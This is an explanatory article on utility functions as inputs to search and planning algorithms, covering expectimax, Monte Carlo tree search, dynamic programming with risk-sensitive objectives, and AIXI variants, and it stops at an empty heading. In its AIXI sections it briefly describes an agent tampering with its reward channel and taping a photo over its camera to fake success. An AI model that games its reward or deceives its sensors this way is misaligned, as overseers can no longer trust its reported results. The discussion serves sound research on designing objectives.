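# Search and planning algorithms with a swappable objective as the model case of a utility maximiser

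## Utility functions as descriptions of behaviour and as parts of a program

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe how people choose, or how they ought to choose. Programmers use them more literally, as parts of a program. A route planner takes a map and a setting, such as shortest time or no tolls, and returns the route that scores best under that setting. With a different setting, the same program can return a different route from the same map.

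A utility function can describe an agent's behaviour or be part of the program that produces it. The statement that an agent acts as if it maximised some utility function is only about behaviour, and it can fit an agent that has no utility function inside it. It is a stronger claim to say that a program maximises the utility function in its settings, because this describes how the program produces its behaviour. The best support for this claim comes from search and planning algorithms whose objective a user can replace. These include chess programs that look ahead through a tree of moves, planners that work out a sequence of actions for a robot, and, at the theoretical extreme, AIXI, an idealised agent that exists only as a mathematical definition.

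### Basic terms

An outcome may be a single prize, the state of the world at some moment, or a whole history, meaning everything that happens from start to finish. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, uses ice cream: 0 for none, 5 for vanilla, 8 for chocolate. The sizes of the numbers start to matter once chance comes in. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by the probability that A leads to it:

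EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Vanilla for certain has a utility of 5. That is worse than a 70% chance of chocolate with nothing otherwise, which has an expected utility of 5.6, but better than a 50% chance, which has an expected utility of 4.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains, and otherwise stays dry with free hands. Two utility functions, U and U′, rank these three outcomes in the same order.

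| Utility function and act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| U, leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| U′, take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| U′, leave umbrella | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The umbrella comes out ahead under U but not under U′. So the choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities as well as on their order. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation. It can change the unit and the zero point, but it leaves the preferences unchanged. For example, multiplying U by 2 and adding 3 gives the two acts scores of 13 and 11, with the umbrella still ahead.

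Most agents act more than once. A reward function expresses utility as one number per step, usually added up over time. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation. A world-model is the part of an agent that predicts what follows from each action, without evaluating it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) builds a world-model from an account of which observations each state of the world produces and a rule for how the state changes when the agent acts. The world-model and a policy together assign a probability to every possible course of events, and the policy's expected utility is the average utility weighted by those probabilities. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map mislabels a motorway as the destination. The drone will set the pizza down in traffic even though its goal is correct.

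The remaining term, *planner*, comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which defines it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. If p is the planner and U is the utility function, then p(U) is the behaviour that p produces when given U. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to model humans, so their planner includes all of a person's rationality and biases. A planner can be short-sighted, error-prone or simply bad, and p(U) is still well defined.

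### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows

Why should anyone's choices fit a utility function at all? The classic answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, a lottery being a probability distribution over outcomes. Levine gives the four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
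- Continuity: small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

If the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

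The proof constructs u from the agent's preferences. A standard method assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of each outcome in between is the probability q at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance q of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. For the ice-cream eater, vanilla has a utility of 0.625, because 5 is 62.5% of 8. The procedure doesn't require looking inside the agent, and an agent can pass every test without storing any numbers. A few choices also don't fix the numbers exactly. Arbital points out that the choices between gambles would look the same if chocolate were worth 8.1, and any value between about 7.15 and 10 gives the same ranking of the 50% gamble, the vanilla and the 70% gamble.

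Several philosophers have objected to the step from "can be represented as having a utility function" to "has one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg. Their main objection is that the same preferences can also be represented in very different ways. For example, suppose the walker's degrees of belief in rain and no rain are 0.36 and 0.16, the squares of the old probabilities, and the walker weights each utility by the square root of the belief. The walker makes the same choices as before, but the beliefs no longer add up to 1 and the rule is no longer expected utility. A defender of the theorem can stipulate that having a utility function just means having the matching preferences, but must then explain why this representation is more useful than the others.

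### The triviality argument

Matters get worse for the descriptive reading when the observer is free to decide, after the fact, what counts as an outcome. In the debate over advanced AI the best-known source of this point is Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah's target was a chain of reasoning that ran roughly as follows: a very capable system will show no inconsistencies that humans could exploit, so it will look like an expected-utility maximiser, so it will pursue some goal with dangerous single-mindedness. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* restates Shah's objection. Set out in full, it goes like this:

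1. Take any behaviour whatever, in the form of a policy π that fixes an action for every situation.
2. Define a utility function over histories that gives 1 to a history in which every action is the one π would take, and 0 to every other history.
3. An agent that follows π gets 1 for certain, whatever the world does, and no policy can get more than 1. So π maximises the expectation of this function.
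4. Since π was arbitrary, every possible policy maximises the expectation of some utility function.
5. A statement that is true of every possible policy cannot distinguish one policy from another.
6. Therefore "it maximises some utility function" carries no information about how an agent behaves, and none about whether it pursues a goal.

A motor wired to a random-number generator passes the test as easily as a chess champion does. For any sequence of movements the motor produces, some function scores that sequence 1 and all others 0. A constant function would be a simpler example, since every policy maximises it, but the function in premise 2 is more damaging because any visible departure from π scores strictly less. Armstrong and Mindermann use a step-by-step version, a reward of 1 whenever the action matches the policy, to construct degenerate pairs of planner and reward that fit a person's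 behaviour without explaining it.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to the claim that an agent maximises *some* utility function. A claim that the agent maximises a particular function, stated in advance, can be false. For example, a walker who leaves the umbrella at home is not maximising the expectation of U in the table. Nobody can write down the function in premise 2 without already knowing the whole policy, so the function predicts nothing that the policy did not already contain.

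### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Coherence arguments derive utility maximisation from the consistency of an agent's choices. Their defenders reply that premise 2 illegitimately lets the utility function depend on anything at all. *A simple toy coherence theorem* formalises this reply in a model where time runs in discrete steps up to a final time T. The current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and utility depends only on the state at T.

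Suppose an agent can reach every state from every other in one step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, no state has higher utility than the agent's current one, since the agent could have moved there instead. This holds whichever state the agent starts in, so the policy is optimal only if all states have equal utility.

The general proof works backwards from the final time T. The value V[S, t] of being in state S at time t is the highest V[S′, t+1] among the states S′ reachable from S. If the policy picks A over B from one starting point, and B over A from another at the same time step, it can be optimal only if V[A, t] = V[B, t]. The final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must then have equal utility. A uniform utility function is the only one that makes the policy optimal exactly when such equalities link all the final states. The result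 holds approximately for a nearly optimal policy, since the two values can then differ only by a small amount ε.

So the claim that an agent maximises a non-uniform utility function over final states does exclude some behaviour. The result requires that there be no earlier rewards, because rewards at every step could again be chosen to favour whatever the policy does, by enough to outweigh everything later. An observer also needs to know the whole policy, including what the agent would do from states it never visits. Someone who only sees the agent sit in one state all day can always suppose that this state has the highest utility. The proof also fails if the agent cannot see the current state.

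Defining a utility function over resources can rule out some behaviour, as defining it over final states does. Levine gives the usual example of an agent with circular preferences that pays for each trade until it has the goods it started with and less money. A utility function over entire trading histories can rank that sequence highest, but a function over goods and money cannot, provided that more money is better when the goods are the same.

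How much the theorems prove is disputed. Arbital states that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent utility function must be using a dominated strategy, one that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any of the theorems usually cited states this. It is clearly right about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which assumes the axioms and doesn't involve losses. The circular trades are a separate argument, and they support only one axiom, transitivity. The objection doesn't apply to the toy theorem, which concerns optimality for fixed final values and involves no trades or exploiters.

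*A simple toy coherence theorem* attributes the triviality objection mostly to ignorance of what coherence means, though a footnote exempts Shah, who knew that the point was misleading in isolation and was using it to make a different one. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both accept that the claim is empty when the utility function may range over anything and has content when its domain is fixed. That leaves the question of who fixes the domain. For a person, an animal or a trained neural network, the observer does, and another observer may choose differently.

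### The utility function as an input

Two programs could make the walker's choice. The first stores the probability of rain and the consequences of each act, takes a utility function as input, calculates the expected utility of both acts and returns the better one. It returns "take" when given U and "leave" when given U′. The second is a single line that returns "take". When the first program is given U, the two behave identically, and U describes them equally well. But the one-line program can't be given U′, because it lacks a utility slot, the input through which a planner receives its utility function.

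A planner with such a slot is the model case of a utility maximiser because its utility function exists before its behaviour does. Nobody has to reconstruct the function from choices, and the type of input that the slot accepts fixes the domain of outcomes. The 1-or-0 function of the triviality argument loses its force because it becomes one more input that a user either did or did not supply. The claim that the program maximises U now implies that the behaviour would have been p(U′) if the input had been U′, which one can check. If the umbrella program had a bug and returned "leave" under U, the output would be a mistake because U would still be in the slot, whereas on the purely descriptive reading the same output is just evidence for a different utility function. Nobody can run these checks on agents whose programs are unreadable, which is why researchers have proposed indirect measures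 of goal-directedness for them.

A programmer could label an input "utility" and have the rest of the code ignore it, so a slot alone does not make the utility function a real part of the agent. Three conditions should also hold. First, replacing U with U′ while holding everything else fixed must change the program's behaviour in the way one would expect from U′. Second, the utility function must be separable from the world-model, so that the probability of rain stays at 0.6 whether getting wet scores 0 or 2. Third, it must be separable from the search, the part that generates and compares courses of action, so that the same procedure works with whichever function is in the slot. The umbrella program meets all three conditions easily because it has only two acts to compare. A chess program has too many courses of action to compare them all, and the shortcuts that make its search fast enough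 to be useful often suit only one objective.

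## Tree search and the place where the utility function enters

### Expectimax

The simplest planner that allows for chance is expectimax, which on a small problem compares every course of action. It represents the future as a tree. At a decision node the agent chooses an action, at a chance node the next state is random, and each leaf is one way for events to end. The program works backwards from the leaves, taking the highest value at a decision node and the probability-weighted average at a chance node:

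```
value(s):
    if s is a leaf: return U(s)        <- the only call to U
    otherwise: return the highest q(s, a) among the actions a

q(s, a):
    return the sum of P(s' | s, a) * value(s') over the next states s'
```

U occurs in only one line. The world-model supplies the available actions, the probabilities and the list of leaves. The search consists of maximising and averaging. Hajishirzi's University of Washington lecture slides, *Expectimax*, give pseudocode with the same structure, which looks up a utility only at terminal states.

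Suppose an agent can earn coins, but doing so takes time. Action L leads to state s1 or s2 with equal probability, and action R always leads to s3. In each of these states, the agent then chooses between two leaves. The table lists each leaf as a pair (coins, minutes) and shows the values under two utility functions, U1 (the number of coins) and U2 (minus the number of minutes).

| State or action | What follows | Value under U1 | Value under U2 |
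|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | (10, 9) or (2, 3), agent's choice | 10 | −3 |
| s2 | (4, 8) or (0, 2), agent's choice | 4 | −2 |
| s3 | (5, 6) or (3, 1), agent's choice | 5 | −1 |
| L | s1 or s2, probability 0.5 each | 7 | −2.5 |
| R | s3 for certain | 5 | −1 |

The program chooses L with U1 and R with U2. It also chooses differently in all three later states, taking the richer leaf under U1 and the quicker one under U2. The user has replaced the utility function and left the probabilities and the rest of the code unchanged.

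Mixing the two functions as U = coins − k × minutes shows where the program switches from L to R. When k is about one half, the best leaves are (10, 9) in s1, (4, 8) in s2 and (3, 1) in s3, so L scores 7 − 8.5k and R scores 3 − k. The scores are equal at k = 8/15, so the program takes L if a minute is weighted at less than about 0.53 coins and R if it is weighted at more.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order, as in the umbrella example. Hajishirzi squares leaf values of 0, 40, 20 and 30, which keeps their order but can change which action expectimax selects.

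Minimax, the classic procedure for two-player games, needs only a ranking of outcomes. It assumes that the opponent picks whatever is worst for the agent, so it takes the lowest value where expectimax takes an average. Games with both dice and an opponent need maximums, minimums and averages. The procedure that combines them is called expectiminimax, which *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023) credits to Michie in 1966. These procedures make different assumptions about the world, but the line that calls U is the same in each.

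A wrong assumption about the world can therefore look like a strange objective. Hajishirzi's slides include a small Pac-Man demonstration, with five games for each pairing of player and ghost type. An expectimax player that assumed the ghosts moved at random won all five games against random ghosts, with an average score of 503. Against ghosts that hunted it, the same player won one game and averaged −303. A minimax player won all ten of its games. The expectimax player's objective was right, but its model of the world was wrong, as with Levine's delivery drone.

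### Stopping before the leaves

Few interesting problems are small enough for a full search. Backgammon has 21 distinct dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, and by Hajishirzi's count a search of depth 2 already covers more than a billion positions. Depth-limited search stops after a fixed number of moves d and estimates how good the position is. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues (2013), in *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search*, write the estimate as a function h that must equal the utility at any state where the game is over. When d is large enough to reach the end of every line of play, the result matches that of a full search. According to *Research Re* (2024), depth-limited minimax uses the same recursion as full minimax and changes only the evaluation function and the definition of a leaf.

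This is a large change for the utility slot, however. In the coins-and-minutes example, a search of depth 1 stops at s1, s2 and s3. If h gives these states values of 10, 4 and 5, the program correctly chooses L for the coins. If the user then puts U2 in the slot but leaves h alone, the program still chooses L, because it never reaches the line that calls U. The user has to replace h as well, and a good h for minutes may take a lot of work to find.

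Pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the decision, also depends on the utility function. At a chance node, it requires the lowest and highest utility that any leaf could have. Lanctot and colleagues describe a method called Star1, which uses these extremes as the values of outcomes it has not searched yet. Suppose the program is using U2 and has found that R is worth −1 and s1 is worth −3. No leaf is worth more than −1, so L can be worth at most (−3 − 1)/2 = −2, and the program can skip s2.

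If the user then switches to U1 but leaves the upper limit at −1, the program finds that R is worth 5 and s1 is worth 10. It calculates a ceiling of (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 for L, skips s2 and wrongly chooses R. The error comes from the upper limit, which someone derived from the old utility function and stored elsewhere, so it occurs even though the function in the slot and the code are both correct.

### Goals stated apart from the action rules

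Classical planners, which work out sequences of actions for robots, logistics and similar tasks, usually take a goal in place of a utility function. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) defines a planning problem by an initial state, a goal and a set of operators, which are rules stating what each action changes. In PDDL, the standard language for such problems, the operators go into a domain file, while the initial state and the goal go into a separate problem file. A user can therefore write many problem files with different goals for the same domain and run the same planner on all of them.

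A goal is a utility function with two values, a high one for every history in which the goal holds at the end and a low one for every other history. If the values are 1 and 0, the expected utility of a plan is the probability that it reaches the goal. Haddawy and Hanks state that these two-valued functions are the only ones for which the plan more likely to reach the goal always has the higher expected utility. For example, suppose the goal is to get at least 4 coins, but the user values every coin equally. A plan that always yields 4 coins is certain to reach the goal. A plan with a 90% chance of 10 coins and otherwise nothing is less likely to reach it, but has the higher expected utility because it yields 9 coins on average.

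The same goal makes the planner indifferent between L and R in the example above. All three states have a leaf with at least 4 coins, so both actions are certain to succeed, and the two extra coins that L yields on average don't affect the choice. Haddawy and Hanks give examples of everyday requests that a simple goal can't express. One is to fetch three books from the library, or two if the third is out on loan. Another is to deliver rocks to a depot where three tons are better than two but less than two is useless.

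Haddawy and Hanks surveyed the AI Planning Systems conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996 and found 67 papers that presented planning algorithms and defined success clearly. Of these, 55 used simple goals, despite the narrow range of objectives such goals can express, because a planner can use the content of a goal to guide its search. If the goal is to have the parcel in Leeds, the planner can look for an operator whose effects include the parcel being in Leeds, then for operators that make this one possible, and so on back to the initial state. It can also estimate how close an unfinished plan is to success.

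A utility function that the planner can call but not inspect gives no such guidance. In the extreme case, the planner has to propose a complete plan, generate every possible outcome, have the function score them, and then start again with another plan. Haddawy and Hanks propose a compromise in which the user builds the utility function out of smaller functions, one for each goal and others for resources such as fuel. These can reward partial success and meeting deadlines, and the planner can still identify the goals. Accepting only certain forms of utility function therefore restricts the objectives a planner can be given, but lets it use that form to search faster.

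### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search deals with large trees by sampling them. It builds up a tree over many rounds, and Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, credit it with sharply narrowing the gap between computers and human players at the board game Go. Each round has four phases:

- Selection: the program moves down through the tree it has built so far, choosing actions by a formula that favours both promising and little-tried ones, until it reaches a node with an untried action.
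- Expansion: it tries one of these actions and adds the resulting state to the tree.
- Simulation: it plays on from there until events come to an end, in the simplest version by choosing actions at random.
- Backpropagation: it scores the result and updates the visit count and the average score of every node it passed through.

When time runs out, the program takes the action at the root with the highest average. It calls U between simulation and backpropagation, to score the end state that the simulation reached. Browne and colleagues point out that, unlike depth-limited minimax, the method does not have to evaluate intermediate states. Its basic form therefore has no h to replace when the user changes the utility function.

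Random simulation alone can be misleading. If the agent in the example picks leaves at random, s1 yields 6 coins on average and s2 yields 2, so L yields 4, the same as R. A program that only averaged random simulations from the root would therefore rate the two actions equally under U1, although L is worth 7 to an agent that chooses well afterwards and R only 5. (Under U2 the random averages are −5.5 for L and −3.5 for R, which happens to be the right order.) Monte Carlo tree search corrects such errors as the tree grows, because the selection phase devotes more and more rounds to the better leaves.

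The usual selection formula is UCB1, which statisticians and computer scientists developed for gamblers facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The program chooses the action j with the highest value of

X̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where X̄ⱼ is the average score of action j so far, nⱼ is the number of times the program has tried it, and n is the total number of tries at that node. The average favours actions that have done well. The square root is a bonus for actions that the program has rarely tried, and it grows slowly while the program is trying something else. UCB1 assumes scores between 0 and 1, so in the example the number of coins has to be divided by 10.

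At s1, the two leaves then score 1.0 and 0.2. After one try of each, their bonuses are equal, so the program picks the richer leaf on the third visit. It does the same on the fourth and fifth. The richer leaf now has four tries and a total of 1.0 + 0.90 = 1.90, while the poorer leaf has one try and a total of 0.2 + 1.79 = 1.99, so the sixth visit goes to the poorer leaf. The program tries the poorer leaf less often as the visits add up, so the average at s1 approaches 10 coins. With enough rounds, the averages for L and R converge to their expectimax values of 7 and 5.

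How easy it is to find where the utility function enters depends on how the programmer has arranged the code. In the Python implementation in the University of Queensland's online textbook, the planner calls a simulator with a state and an action, and the simulator returns the next state and the reward together. The textbook recommends simulators because they are often easier to write than the transition probabilities are to work out, as in a strategy game like StarCraft. But because the simulator combines the world-model and the reward function, a user who wants to change the objective has to edit the simulator, or discard its rewards and calculate others from the states.

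### Why planners that add up rewards cannot take every utility function

The Queensland planner receives its reward in instalments and adds them up. Many planners do this, because it allows them to merge parts of the tree. If two routes lead to the same state, the planner works out the best continuation once and uses it for both. The general technique is dynamic programming, and its central equation, with r for the reward of a step, is

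V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

Such a planner cannot always maximise a utility function of the total reward by applying the function to each reward separately. Suppose the user is averse to risk and values a total payment at its square root, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before. Payments of 9 and then 0 have a total of 9 and a utility of 3. Payments of 4 and then 4 have a total of 8 and a utility of about 2.83, so the first sequence is better. The simplest way to put this utility function into the planner is to take the square root of each payment, but the sums are then 3 + 0 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 4, so the planner chooses the second sequence.

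Koenig and Simmons (1993) suspected in *Utility-Based Planning* that researchers had neglected attitudes to risk because they assumed this replacement would work. As an example of a planner that needs such an attitude, they describe a robot in a race where only first place counts. If the robot is slightly slower than its rivals, it should take chances that make its average time worse.

Choosing better step rewards does not solve the problem in general. Koenig and Simmons show this with an agent that values a total cost at minus its square root, which makes it risk-seeking, but less so as costs add up. The agent reaches a state having already incurred a cost of either 0.10 or 1.00. There it must choose between lottery A, a certain cost of 0.48, and lottery B, which costs 0.10 or 1.00 with equal chances.

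| Cost already spent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.762 | −0.748 | B |
| 1.00 | −1.217 | −1.232 | A |

Both rows have the same state and lotteries but different best choices, so a planner that computes one best action for the state will be wrong in one of the two cases. It could avoid this by expanding the rest of the tree separately for each route and applying the utility function to the totals at the leaves, as expectimax does. But it would then no longer merge routes that reach the same state, and the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

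With a linear or exponential utility function, past rewards and costs don't change the ranking of the options. If the function is linear, they add the same constant to the utility of every option. If u(c) = eᶜ, where c is the total reward and costs count as negative, then having already received w multiplies every option's utility by the same positive number, eʷ, because e^(w+c) = eʷ · eᶜ. For example, lottery A scores 0.619 and lottery B scores 0.636. A previous cost of 1.00 multiplies both scores by 0.37, so B remains ahead. Koenig and Simmons use this property to turn a planning problem with exponential utility into an ordinary one, which existing planners can solve without changes to their code.

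Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that there are no other exceptions among continuous objectives that depend on the total reward, when the number of steps is fixed and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Dynamic programming chooses the best continuation for each state separately. This works only if a better continuation stays better when chance mixes it with other possibilities.
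2. This is essentially the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so a continuous objective that satisfies it must rank behaviour in the same way as the expected value of some utility function.
3. Dynamic programming also ignores the reward received so far, so adding the same amount to every outcome must never reverse a ranking.
4. The only utility functions that meet this last condition are the linear and the exponential ones.

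The result also covers planners that track the full probability distribution of future rewards. The extra information doesn't let them optimise more objectives exactly, because they still leave out information about the past. If the planner discounts later rewards, even exponential functions can't be optimised exactly unless the planner adjusts the exponent at each step.

### Widening the slot with a record of the past

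The remedy is to include the running total in the state. The two rows of the table above then describe different states, and the planner can choose B in one and A in the other. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call this running total the stock. They show that dynamic programming over pairs of state and stock can optimise many objectives that it could not handle before, including a wide range of utility functions and measures that focus on the worst outcomes. The drawback is a much larger set of states, since the planner has to find a separate answer for each possible total.

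The stock also gives the user a new way to set the objective. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained one agent to play the video game Pong, then used the stock to specify the score it should reach. The agent could reach a range of scores without further training.

Tree search can keep a record of the past with less computation, because it only considers situations it reaches. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2023) adapted Monte Carlo tree search to do this in *Monte Carlo tree search algorithms for risk-aware and multi-objective reinforcement learning*. Their program keeps the sum of the rewards the agent has already received in the real environment. In each round it adds the rewards from the path through the tree and from the random simulation, which gives the total for one complete course of events. During backpropagation it applies the utility function u to this total and adds the result to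 the score of each action on the path. The selection formula and the final choice then use the average of these utilities. The call to u is now in a single line of the backpropagation code, outside the simulator.

The reward in this program can also be a list of quantities, such as coins and minutes, which u combines into one number. It then matters whether the planner applies u before or after averaging. Hayes and colleagues use a test case in which the agent has an equal chance of receiving one unit of each of two goods or nothing, and u multiplies the two amounts. The average utility is 0.5, but the average amount of each good is also 0.5, and the utility of those averages is only 0.25. Averaging the utilities is right for someone who will live through one outcome, such as a patient choosing a treatment. Applying u to the averages suits someone who will repeat the choice many times and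 cares about the overall result.

Hayes and colleagues don't prove that their search finds the best action. In *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026) prove this for a different algorithm, but only for exponential objectives. Their algorithm replaces the average at each decision node with (1/β) · ln of the average of e^(β × cost), where a larger β means more aversion to risk. Exponential objectives are again the family that dynamic programming can handle, and the proof uses that fact.

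Some objectives depend on more of the past than a running total. A user may want a robot to spread its time evenly over the rooms of a building, so the value of entering a room depends on how often the robot has already been there. In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) study objectives that depend on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. They prove that in some problems a policy that uses the history does strictly better than every policy that uses only the current state and the time. Their planner includes a record of past visits in the state and runs Monte Carlo tree search on the resulting problem. Earlier researchers had solved the fixed-length version exactly with dynamic programming, but only for very small problems, because the number of possible records grows combinatorially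 with the number of steps.

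## AIXI-style agents and what kinds of utility function a planner can accept

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, keeps its entire history, whereas a planner that records a running total or a list of past visits keeps only part of it. AIXI also starts without a model of its surroundings and has to learn one from experience. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a theory than an algorithm, because no computer could run it exactly and a program can only approach its choices in the limit. But AIXI's search is unlimited, so it needs no shortcuts that suit one objective better than another. This makes it easier to see which utility functions a planner can accept in principle.

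### AIXI's action rule

At each step t, AIXI takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. If its life ends after step m, it chooses a_t by this rule:

```
a_t = argmax   Σ    max     Σ    ...  max   Σ   (r_t + ... + r_m) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))
        a_t   e_t  a_t+1  e_t+1       a_m  e_m                      q
```

The last sum is over every program q that outputs the percepts e_1 to e_m when given the actions a_1 to a_m, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

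This sum is the world-model. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and it is removed from the sum once its output contradicts a percept that AIXI has received. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), predictions made this way have the lowest cumulative error on average over all computable environments. The alternating maximums and sums are expectimax, with percepts in place of next states. The bracketed term scores each possible future by its total reward.

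Suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs fit the past. Program A is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pulling a lever and 0 for waiting. Program B is 12 bits long and gives 0 for pulling and 3 for waiting. A has four times the weight of B, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Pulling has an expected reward of 0.8 and waiting 0.6, so AIXI pulls the lever. If B were only 11 bits long, its probability would be one third, and AIXI would wait for an expected reward of 1. (The rule leaves out the division that turns weights into probabilities, because it is the same for every action.)

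### Why the original has no utility slot

The rule fixes what is in the bracket, so nobody can put a utility function of their own there to change what AIXI maximises. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters. That is slightly too strong, since someone has to choose the programming language used to measure program length, and a bad choice can make AIXI perform badly forever.

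A user who wants AIXI to collect coins has to arrange for the environment to send a reward with each coin, and AIXI then has to learn that coins bring reward. *From AGI to ASI* counts reward functions among AIXI's hypotheses about the world, alongside the laws by which the world changes. Programs A and B above differ only in their rewards, and AIXI treats that difference as a factual question about its environment. Two copies of AIXI, one in a world that rewards coins and one in a world that rewards speed, would behave identically until their percepts differed. The umbrella program, by contrast, acted on U′ from its first decision.

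So AIXI has a utility function, the total reward it receives, but no slot for a different one. Anyone who uses AIXI to argue that intelligence and goals are independent, as Stuart Armstrong has, needs a modified version. The fixed objective also has a practical drawback. Because AIXI maximises a signal, it would tamper with its own input channel to receive high rewards if it could, as Mennen (2012) points out in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

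### From percepts to histories and programs

The simplest way to make the objective swappable is to replace the total reward with a function U of the whole history of actions and percepts. Mennen credits this version to another contributor, Anja. It allows many more objectives, but U still depends only on what the agent does and perceives. Suppose an agent can either fill a warehouse, which works nine times out of ten, or tape a photograph of a full warehouse over its camera, which always works. If U counts what the camera shows, taping scores 1 and filling scores 0.9 on average. Since the history includes the agent's actions, the user could penalise taping, but would have to foresee every other way of fooling the camera.

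Mennen's solution uses the structure of AIXI's rule. The total reward multiplies the whole sum over programs, so one can move it inside the sum without changing the result. It then multiplies each program's weight separately, and one can replace it with a function of the program and the actions:

Σ U(q, a_1 … a_m) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

This U can depend on everything that q computes, including events that the agent never observes. It can assign 0 to a program in which the warehouse is empty behind the photograph and 1 to a program in which it is full, even if both output the same images.

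Anja raised two objections in the comments. The first was that histories are already general enough. One can score a history by averaging U(q, a_1 … a_m) over all the programs that fit it, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent then makes the same choices as Mennen's. For example, if programs with a full warehouse have 70% of the weight after a certain history, that history scores 0.7. This is correct, but the score depends on the world-model, so a user who changes the programs' prior weights also has to change the history function, while Mennen's function can stay the same.

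The second objection, from Anja, was that Mennen's version prevents self-deception only if the user can specify which programs contain it. Mennen replied that the agent already considers the honest program and its imitation separately. That reply addresses the planner, but Anja's objection concerns the person who has to write U. The function must be able to find the warehouse in any program, including ones nobody has seen. If the real world is too complex for any program in the mixture, U will only score approximations. These get their weight from predicting percepts, so they may be wrong about the warehouse.

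The table lists the possible inputs, including the world states that most of the earlier planners used.

| Input to the utility function | Example | What the world-model has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Current percept | The reward, or the image from a camera | The probability of each next percept |
| Whole history | The number of different images seen so far | The probability of each sequence of percepts, given the actions |
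| State of the world | The amount of stock in the warehouse | A fixed set of states for which the function has values, and the probability of each |
| Program and actions | The stock, as computed inside each program | The separate programs, as well as their combined predictions |

### When the model no longer contains the states

World states are the easiest input for a person to work with, as long as that person also wrote the world-model. If the agent can replace the model with a better one, the new model may not contain those states. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent models the world with classical physics, and its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and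 may not appear at all, the utility function assigns no value to any state of the new model, so the planner cannot score any plan.

De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things that a model represents. De Blanc proposes translating each new state into a probability distribution over the old states and averaging their utilities. To find a translation, de Blanc's program looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. It compares the models' predictions of the next state after every action and of what the sensors will show. The program starts with random maps and improves them in small steps.

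The test agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends with the old ends and the cells next to them with their old counterparts. It matched the middle cell with the two old inner cells, at probabilities of about 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility function gives 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to the other cells, as hoped. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one.

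The program doesn't use the utility function, so the same translation works for any utility function. But if two old states behaved the same way and the user valued only one of them, nothing in the program would keep them distinct. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also works only if the old and new models have a finite number of states and the same sensors and actions.

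AIXI avoids ontological crises because the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever model the agent adopts. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

### When expected utility does not converge

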